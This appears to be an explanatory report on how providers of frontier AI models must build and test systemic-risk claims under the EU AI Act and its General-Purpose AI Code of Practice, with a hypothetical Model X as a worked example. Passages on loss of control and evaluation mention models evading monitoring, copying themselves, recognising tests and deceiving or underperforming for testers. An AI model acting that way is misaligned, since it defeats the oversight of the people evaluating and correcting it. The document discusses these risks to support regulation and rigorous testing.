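# Evidence for systemic-risk claims under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

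## The law, the Code and who must show what

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns finished AI systems in particular uses, but a smaller part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and on which other companies build their products. Every company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market (its "provider") must document it. Providers of the most capable models must also find out whether the model could cause large-scale harm, reduce that risk, and be able to show that they have done both to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

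The Act states these heavier duties in a few lines. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out in detail what a provider should test, what it should write down and how it should justify going ahead with a model. The Commission published this forty-page chapter, by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in July 2025, along with separate chapters on transparency and copyright. Here "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless another is named.

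### Which models count

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. Even a serious danger does not meet the first condition if any small model already poses it.

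The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the models it covers change as the field advances. The European Commission acknowledged this in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and said that a handful of companies were then developing such models.

A model can enter the category in two ways. Under Article 51, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The count is cumulative, as the European Commission (2025) repeated in its guidelines for providers. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII to the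 Act. They begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and must do so when necessary.

Training computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a provider can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. This matters under Article 52, which requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, it rejects the arguments and the model stays in the category.

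This right of rebuttal is the first place where the Act calls for evidence about risk, and the provider must supply it. The law blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that under the Commission's guidelines the case must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider therefore needs something close to an evaluation to escape the duty to evaluate its model. If it knows at the start of a training run that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. At that point it has no finished model to test, so it can offer little beyond forecasts or results from smaller models.

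A provider can also try to have a model's designation lifted by requesting a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers' duties usually do not apply to a company that only modifies someone else's model, because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

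### The duties and the ten commitments

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model, which includes attacking it deliberately to find its weaknesses
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose in the EU
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

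The Commission summarises the same duties in its notice on a complaints channel for downstream providers. These are companies that build on another company's model, and they can complain if they think the model's provider has broken the rules.

Providers must also keep technical documentation, a duty that applies to general-purpose models more widely. Under Article 53, the documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and the provider must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. For models with systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues list four items: the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems (as far as the provider knows), its evaluation strategies and results, and the safety mitigations. A provider that has signed the Code (a signatory) keeps this documentation for at least ten years after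 placing the model on the market.

The Code turns these duties into ten commitments. The matches in the right-hand column below are approximate, because most commitments cite Article 55(1) as a whole rather than a specific duty within it.

| Commitment | What signatories promise | Duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Adopt, apply and update a company-wide document on how they assess, reduce and accept systemic risks | Assess and reduce risk |
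| 2. Risk identification | Find the model's systemic risks and describe how each could turn into harm | Assess and reduce risk |
| 3. Risk analysis | Gather information, evaluate the model, estimate each risk, monitor after release | Evaluate the model |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria in advance and proceed only if the risk meets them | Assess and reduce risk |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model's behaviour and use less dangerous, including under attack | Assess and reduce risk |
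| 6. Security mitigations | Guard the model against theft and unauthorised access or release | Cybersecurity |
| 7. Model Report | Report to the AI Office on each model before placing it on the market | Assess and reduce risk |
| 8. Responsibility | Allocate responsibility and resources for managing systemic risk | Assess and reduce risk |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them | Incident reporting |
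| 10. Documentation | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries | Technical documentation |

Signatories have to work out for themselves which systemic risks a model poses, starting from the five kinds of harm in the legal definition. There are four risks, however, that no signatory may leave out. The Code calls them the specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging
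- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions

### What signing is worth

The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with interested parties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways.

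According to the Code's opening objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under European law, a provider that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming the provider complies, but a code of practice creates no such presumption. Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published, and Article 55 has a parallel rule for the systemic-risk duties.

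The EU confirmed this weaker status in the summer of 2026, when it amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus changed very little for general-purpose models, leaving Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 as they were, along with the threshold, the right of rebuttal and every duty described above. But it rewrote Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act, and must instead assess whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. The lawmakers' reason, given in recital 41, was that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need formal approval. Article 53 still mentions an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone, so recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

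A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the provider has to justify the standard it chose as well as show that it met it, while a signatory can rely on the Code as an agreed standard and show only that it met it.

In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed all the chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also includes many smaller companies to which the Safety and Security chapter will probably never apply. It had 28 names in the spring; eight have since left the list and one has joined, but none of the large developers left. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the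 leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan also argued that the rules would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. In *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*, The Brussels Times quoted a Commission spokesperson's reply that companies choosing other means of compliance "risk facing increased regulatory scrutiny". Article 55 still applies to any Meta model classified as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed and are applying the Code, which makes it the closest thing to a common standard of evidence. The signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired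 by the AI Office, which is meant to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent.

### A standard of evidence that moves

The Code contains few numbers on how good the evidence has to be. Instead, it uses three terms that Samwald and colleagues define in the glossary.

"Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best for assessing and reducing those risks. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or even more innovative methods.

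Under the Code, a company that does what its competitors do has reached best practice but not the state of the art. Many industries use the second term more loosely, so a company there can apply it to matching its competitors. The Code's stricter definition prevents a small group of companies from setting a low bar by agreeing on it, because outside research can advance the state of the art without their consent.

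Several of the most important commitments require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, eliciting their full capabilities, modelling risks and estimating the size of those risks. Others, such as those on safety mitigations and monitoring after release, require only appropriate measures. However, signatories recognise in recital (a) that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

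Suppose a provider tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, using a set of written questions that all its competitors also use. The next year, researchers show that such questions predict real laboratory work poorly and that trials with human participants do better. The old test then no longer satisfies the Code, even though the Code's text has not changed. The provider needs a new test. Its evidence must also include a record of why it chose that test, because signatories must keep justifications for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method.

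The drawback is that the glossary does not say who decides where the forefront lies, so a provider cannot be sure in advance that its evidence will be enough, and the AI Office has no fixed list to check it against. A fixed list would have been easier to apply, but in such a fast-moving field it would have gone out of date, probably within months. The drafters chose the moving standard knowingly. Signatories agree to read the whole text in the light of its purpose, so that it stays relevant as AI develops.

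Two principles in the recitals adjust how much evidence a given risk calls for. Under the proportionality principle in recital (c), the level of scrutiny and documentation should match the size of the risk, and a provider need not repeat an assessment that still fits the model. The precautionary principle in recital (g) matters most where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. A provider cannot drop a risk merely because nobody has measured it well, and must consider where adoption and research are heading.

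The two principles can conflict. A provider that wants the lighter treatment has to show that the risk is small, which is hard when the data are thin. But the precautionary recital's only concrete consequence is for which risks a provider must identify. It sets no rule on how much doubt is tolerable when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### The dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office collected information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

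Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. The AI Omnibus did not move this date. News of a delayed AI Act refers to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as biometric identification. The Omnibus postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

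Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. For newer models, the duties apply from the start, and signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report before each model reaches the market.

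## Turning a systemic risk into claims that can be tested

A provider that has to justify releasing a model needs a claim that test results could contradict, for instance that attackers of a certain skill, using the model with certain tools, would fail at a certain task. The name of a risk, such as "cyber offence", cannot be tested in this way. Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code cover most of the work of turning a named risk into such a claim, and Measure 7.3 sets out how much of this work must appear in the Model Report.

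### Listing the risks and writing scenarios

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory lists the risks that its model could pose in addition to the four specified ones. Samwald and colleagues give examples that include damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The signatory then considers how each risk could arise from the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools, permissions and setting allow it to do). Risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk stay on the list.

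Critics disagree about how much the wider search achieves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. It finds fundamental rights almost absent from the four specified risks, except under manipulation. The Dutch group ALLAI, which took part in the consultations, was more positive. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the removal of an earlier division into "selected" and "other" risks. Both views have merit, because a signatory must look for large-scale discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no such risk, in which case it doesn't have to develop a scenario or run a test. The signatory must describe its search in the Model Report, so the AI Office can judge whether the search was serious, but the report may contain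 no test results on the risks that the signatory dropped.

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each remaining risk, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail. The Code contains no template, but SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, offers one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the type of attack. For cyber offence, the published lists they use yield 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favour attacks with a historical record and attacks in which AI would help most. They concede that this selection leans towards familiar attacks, which is a real limitation because part of the worry about new models is that they will make unfamiliar attacks possible.

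The provider of Model X, a hypothetical model, has signed the Code. Under cyber offence, the provider describes a scenario in which a small criminal group without experts uses the model to carry out an intrusion from start to finish. The scenario includes an actor and a vector but no target, even though breaking into a dental practice is very different from breaking into a power grid operator.

Measure 7.3 has no separate entry for scenarios, so signatories report them to the AI Office in the results of their risk modelling and in the explanation of their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into products.

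### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 3.1 requires "model-independent information", meaning research that does not depend on testing the model. Signatories can draw on incident databases, scientific literature, market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts or the public. The provider of the invented Model X would want to know how many such criminal groups exist, how often they attack, how far they get without AI and how much rival models already help them. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether Model X increases the risk. Signatories must also use this research to design the model evaluations. Measure 7.3 does not list the research separately either, but signatories must include any information relevant to understanding their results.

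Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, builds on the scenarios and specifies the pathways by which the harm could come about. Murray and colleagues offer a quantitative method, in which the expected harm per year from one scenario is

number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

In one method, researchers break the probability that an attack succeeds into steps. If an attacker has to complete every step, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the steps. If several independent routes lead to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail. The researchers estimate each quantity first for attackers without AI, then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a simulation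 combines these into a distribution of possible harm. The Code does not prescribe a method, but the Model Report must describe the results of whichever one the signatory used.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. A signatory may express it as ranges of percentages and euros, as a pair of ratings ("unlikely" and "high impact") or as a single word such as "moderate". It must justify the estimate in the Model Report. It must also compare the risk that remains with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, one whose capabilities testers have drawn out as fully as they can. The difference shows how much the signatory's case depends on its mitigations.

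### Four kinds of claim

To argue that a scenario will not come true, a provider can claim that the model cannot do what the scenario requires, that mitigations prevent it, that the model does not tend to behave that way, or that the model adds no risk beyond that of an earlier model. The Code has requirements relevant to each of these claims, though it does not list the claims as such.

One sound demonstration is enough to refute a claim that a model lacks an ability, but confirming the claim is harder, since a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Signatories must therefore at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario, and give the model the kind of tools it would have in its expected use. A testable claim about an invented Model X would be: "With its safeguards removed, and with any tools a small criminal group could obtain, Model X completes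 fewer than 20% of the intrusion exercises in our suite unaided."

A provider that relies on mitigations may concede that its model has the capability. It must then show that refusal training, filters or limits on access hold up under attack, with deeper testing the more its decision depends on them. It needs a much stronger claim than "the model usually refuses", because a malicious user can rephrase a request until something works. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewording each item in several ways and also placing it in a simulated deployment. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they were based on a model's worst response to each item instead of the average.

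Claims about propensity concern what a model does when it could do otherwise, and the evidence for them is its behaviour across many varied situations. If testers see no bad behaviour in 3,000 independent trials, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave about a thousand times a day. This bound also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The Code addresses that assumption by listing a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and by requiring signatories to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers.

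The claim that a model adds no risk can save a provider a lot of work. Under Appendix 2, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences
- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

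The comparison's reliability depends on the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. ALLAI also objects that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The condition about scenarios partly addresses this objection, but it depends on what the provider foresees.

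Comparing a model with competitors' releases is a different argument. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider might change its safety approach because rivals are deploying capable but potentially unsafe models. On 17 July 2026 the AI Office told the signatories' taskforce that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the AI Office set strict conditions on evidence and procedure.

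How much each claim is worth depends on the risk:

| Specified risk | The model cannot do it | Mitigations prevent it | It does not tend to do it | It adds no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Testable in parts; nobody can build a weapon as a test | Often the main claim for a capable model | Weak: a malicious user needs only an obedient model | Can fail if more people get access or restrictions loosen |
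| Cyber offence | Testable from start to finish on an isolated network | Testable, but defenders make similar requests for good reasons | Matters mainly for agents that might attack without instructions | Scores are easy to compare; new tools can upset the comparison |
| Loss of control | Testable for component skills, such as evading monitoring | Controls must hold against the model itself | The central claim, and doubtful if the model recognises tests | Weak: benchmarks may miss a change in tendencies |
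| Harmful manipulation | Testable on individuals, hardly on populations | Hard: manipulative text can look like ordinary persuasion | Testable in conversation; irrelevant if a user asks for propaganda | Can fail if the model reaches many more people |

A claim about biological risk can hold for one version of a model and fail for another. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations have focused on standard public releases and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can materially change a model's biological risk. A claim about mitigations therefore has to specify the version and the users it covers. GovAI also found that providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their biological evaluations are hard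 to compare.

### Why cyber claims are easier to test

Testers can run a full cyberattack on an isolated network without hurting anyone. The result is usually clear, because the model either got into the target machine or did not. Past attacks provide a baseline, and much of the damage can be measured in money. Testers also don't have to determine what the model is inclined to do, since in the usual scenario a human attacker supplies the intention.

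Claims about loss of control lack most of these advantages. Murray and colleagues note that a baseline without AI does not carry over in the same way, because there is no earlier rate of loss of control to compare with. Testers can measure component skills, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine. But a model with all those skills might never use them against its operators, so the case also depends on its propensity to do so. If the model behaves well because it has detected the test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

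Manipulation is hard to test because of the scale of the outcome. A researcher can measure whether a conversation with a model changes one person's mind, but the specified risk concerns large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions, and nobody can ethically manipulate an election as a test. Even changing one mind in a hundred would affect 100,000 people in a population of ten million, but a simple two-group trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to detect a shift that small reliably. The Code's description of the risk also stresses influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so asking them whether they were manipulated will not settle the question.

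At the taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026, the AI Office said that the property a test measures must lie on a pathway to harm and that the test's setting must match the scenario. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the discussion covered manipulation through chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content.

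These scenarios call for different tests. In the chatbot scenario, harm arises through long exchanges with a user who may come to trust the model, so the test should involve many turns and measure what the person believes or does afterwards. In the application scenario, another company instructs the model and may give it personal data about the user, so the test should include both the instructions and the data. People who read mass-produced content never talk to the model, so the test there should measure whether a campaign can cheaply produce a large volume of varied, convincing text, which a high score for persuasive conversation would not establish.

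Emmerson and colleagues found some evidence that the setting matters especially for manipulation. They asked a human rater, who did not know how the items had been altered, whether each one still tested the same harm as the original. The rater agreed in 83% of cases overall, but least consistently for manipulation. A provider that moves a manipulation question into a more realistic setting may therefore measure something else. Emmerson and colleagues also acknowledge that matching benchmarks to legal risk categories takes judgement, and that experts may reasonably disagree. Under the AI Office's test of relevance, a provider must still make that judgement, but it must also explain how its score relates to the harm.

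### What the tier for Model X leaves out

The provider of the hypothetical Model X sets a risk tier for its scenario. The model reaches this tier when it completes 20% of a suite of start-to-finish intrusion exercises unaided. The tier is measurable, lies on the pathway to harm and matches the scenario fairly well, but it omits a good deal.

A claim about what a model can do "unaided" leaves out the effect of a little human help. Suppose each exercise has five steps and the invented model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes 0.7⁵ of the exercises, or about 17%, which is below the tier's 20% threshold. If a member of the group can do one of the steps by hand, or buys stolen passwords that make it unnecessary, the group completes 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and passes the threshold with the same model.

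The tier also leaves out how many people attack and how often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes €200,000 of damage. The total damage is €2 million a year. If the invented Model X attracts another 50 groups and lets every group make 40 attempts a year, the total rises to €16 million, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. This mechanism is plausible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyber risk and finds that the increase from AI came from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, rather than from any single factor.

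The percentage also does not distinguish between targets. A model that breaks into badly maintained office networks and one that breaks into simulated industrial plants can both score 15%. The tier covers only groups without experts, so it would not capture a model's ability to save a skilled team weeks of work.

The tier can still be useful. Signatories must define tiers in terms of capabilities, but they may add other measures, including risk estimates. The provider of the invented Model X could keep its 20% threshold and add a second condition for attacks with human help, or for exercises that simulate critical infrastructure. It should also explain why it chose 20% and this suite. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that providers decide what counts as "safe", what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels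 them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to justify their tiers, but a provider can justify a number without listing the alternatives it rejected.

### What "moderate" commits a provider to

A provider can do all of this and still sum up the risk as "moderate". Murray and colleagues argue that qualitative terms such as "significantly" are "much harder to falsify" than numbers. If a provider predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts can look for the mistake. But almost any outcome is compatible with "moderate", and two providers can use the word for very different levels of risk. Reviewers can also challenge a number more easily. In a small check of their method, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review without saying that three were deliberately false, and the expert challenged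 all three.

The Code's drafters had reason to allow risks to be described in words rather than numbers, because the science does not yet support numbers for most of these risks. SaferAI's own work bears this out. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact cyber figures for decisions at this stage. Their nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is where a regulator most needs an answer. SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyber offence, and a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

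A numerical estimate may still be impossible to refute. If a provider puts the chance of losing control of its model at one in 10,000 per year, ten years without a loss of control would not confirm the estimate, because that outcome would be about 90% likely even if the true chance were one in 100 per year.

A qualitative rating becomes more useful when the provider says what would change it. For the invented Model X, "moderate" could mean that the provider expects the model to stay below the 20% tier and expects no confirmed case, in the first six months, of a group without experts using it to complete an intrusion. If either expectation fails, the rating goes up. Some of the evidence would come from monitoring after release. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement providers' pre-release tests.

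## Running model evaluations that count as evidence

The provider of the hypothetical Model X has a claim and a 20% tier, and now needs a test result that would persuade someone outside the company. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but the testers may also have used too few exercises, given the model poor tools or missed a bug, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code set requirements meant to rule out these other explanations.

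### Full evaluations and lighter ones

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, in the modalities relevant to the risk. For example, if a model can read photographs and photographs would help an attacker, the tests must include photographs. Providers may choose the method, as long as it suits the model and the risk. The measure's examples include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, red-teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), simulations and stand-ins for classified material. They also include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with the model than without it, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

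The provider's evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks. The aim is to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and abilities that nobody planned for. A fixed suite can measure only what its writers thought of. The exercises for Model X would show whether it can break into a network, but they would miss an ability to identify the victims most likely to pay. Open-ended testing rarely produces a percentage to compare with a tier. It is probably most useful for suggesting new scenarios and exercises.

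Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market and repeat after certain later changes. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as short automated tests, which do not have to meet Appendix 3. The signatory runs them at trigger points that it describes and justifies in its Framework. It can define the trigger points by time, training computation, stage of development, the number of people with access, computation during use, or new tools. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, also recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the more rigorous and costly tests for the cases that need them.

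The exemption is sensible, since nobody can repeat a two-month human study at every stage of training. But a lighter test serves as a warning, and a provider can't later present it as if it met Appendix 3. The exemption also doesn't cover the lightweight benchmarks used to support a claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer", because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run them.

### Three standards of rigour

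Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary gives examples of how to show each one, and says the right way to do so will differ between risks and methods.

Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting, and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. A signatory can show it by:

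- using enough test items, and measuring statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists)
- disclosing the settings of the test environment, and controlling for other factors that could explain the result
- keeping test material out of the training data, for instance by respecting "canary strings", marker text that lets developers find and exclude it
- running the test again under different conditions, changing individual parts such as the strength of the prompt or of the mitigations
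- reading the model's transcripts in detail
- preventing bias among human graders, for instance by hiding which condition an answer came from or by reporting how often graders agree
- using techniques that make the model's workings more visible, such as reasoning traces that are legible and represent what happens inside the model
- measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight
- disclosing how the team creates and manages new tests

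A common failure is a score that depends on how the testers phrase the question. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) cites research in which different phrasings and formats led to substantially different benchmark results. Scores on one science benchmark also varied across ten runs with the same phrasing and format. A provider that reports a single run hides this variation and may not be aware of it.

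External validity means that the provider has calibrated the evaluation well enough for its results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. The glossary suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. Paskov and colleagues give Meta's testing of Llama 3 as an example of failure. Meta tested whether the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for people cheaply removing its safeguards through further training. The result could therefore be accurate for the model as released but still be a poor guide to the risk.

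A difference between an evaluation and the real world can still distort the score after the provider documents it, so the provider should also state the likely direction of each error. For example, if the exercises for Model X contain no human defenders, the score probably overstates what the model could do against a well-run company. If they also allow no human help, the score understates what a criminal group could do with it.

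Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. A signatory can show it through peer review or successful repetition by an independent party, by using public interfaces, standards and tools, or by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation. Evaluations commonly fall short because details are missing. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 human uplift studies. The experts expected three of the studies never to be published, for commercial or security reasons. The paper also notes that published studies often omit key details of method for safety reasons. Secure release to the AI Office avoids much of this problem, since a provider can make a test on biological weapons reproducible without publishing it.

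Evaluation researchers knew these standards before the Code adopted them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, collects practices that may promote the same three. Some apply to many kinds of test, and others are specific to benchmarks or human uplift studies. RAND groups them by design, implementation, execution and documentation. It drew on established practice in statistics, psychology, economics, biology and machine learning, and wrote for both providers and the regulators who judge evaluations. RAND calls the suggestions preliminary, so they are useful as a checklist but are not a settled standard.

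The 2024 paper, most of whose authors worked at RAND, gives examples of such practices: randomising the order of questions, specifying the random seeds, and recording how the team recruited its outside experts and how long those experts had access to the model. It also proposes "portability", meaning that different institutions can easily run the same test on their own machines. The Code did not make portability a separate standard, although its examples for reproducibility include public tools.

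### What a score of 10% means for Model X

The provider of the hypothetical Model X runs 60 intrusion exercises, and the model completes six. The score of 10% is half the tier's threshold, but that margin is uncertain because the 60 exercises are only a sample of those the provider could have written, and another 60 would have given a somewhat different score.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low rates better than the simplest textbook formula. If the model completes a share *p* of *n* exercises, the limits are

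[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 4.7% to 20.1%. The upper end reaches the tier, so the test has not excluded a true rate of 20%. If the provider writes 240 exercises and the model completes 24, the score is still 10%, but the interval narrows to between 6.8% and 14.4%.

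The choice of interval matters in a case this close. A provider that cares only about how high the rate might be could use a one-sided 95% limit, with *z* = 1.645. For six out of 60, this limit is about 18.2%, below the tier. Statisticians could defend either choice, but a provider that chooses after seeing the score is in effect choosing the result. Fixing the method of analysis beforehand prevents this. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them. Two of the co-authors work at the AI Office.

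The formula assumes that the exercises are a random sample of the tasks the claim covers, and that success on one is independent of success on another. The second assumption fails if the provider reaches 240 exercises by writing four variants of each of the original 60. If results within each group of four have a correlation of 0.5, the 240 exercises carry about as much information as 96 independent ones, and the interval widens to 5.5% to 17.6%. If the model always succeeds or fails on all four variants together, the 240 exercises carry no more information than the original 60.

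The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for whether the testers got the best performance out of the model. A badly run test with 240 exercises will therefore give a precise but wrong estimate of what the model can do.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model shows in a test, so that testers can measure the full range it could probably attain. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques. Its examples are further training, better prompts, and adapting the rate limits, the tools, the computation the model may use when answering, and the scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, act and check its work over many steps).

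Testers must at least match the skill of the attacker in the risk scenario. The criminals in the scenario for Model X have no experts, but they can download a public agent framework and copy tricks from a forum, so the testers need both. Since the claim assumes that the safeguards are gone, the testers should also use a version of the model that does not refuse. The separate duty to minimise under-elicitation still applies, so testing must be thorough even when the attackers in the scenario are amateurs.

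The testers then match their evaluations to the way people will use the model. They must cover integrations that the provider plans or is considering, as well as those already in use for similar models if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company with no plans for a coding agent may therefore have to test its model as one, because competitors' customers already use such agents.

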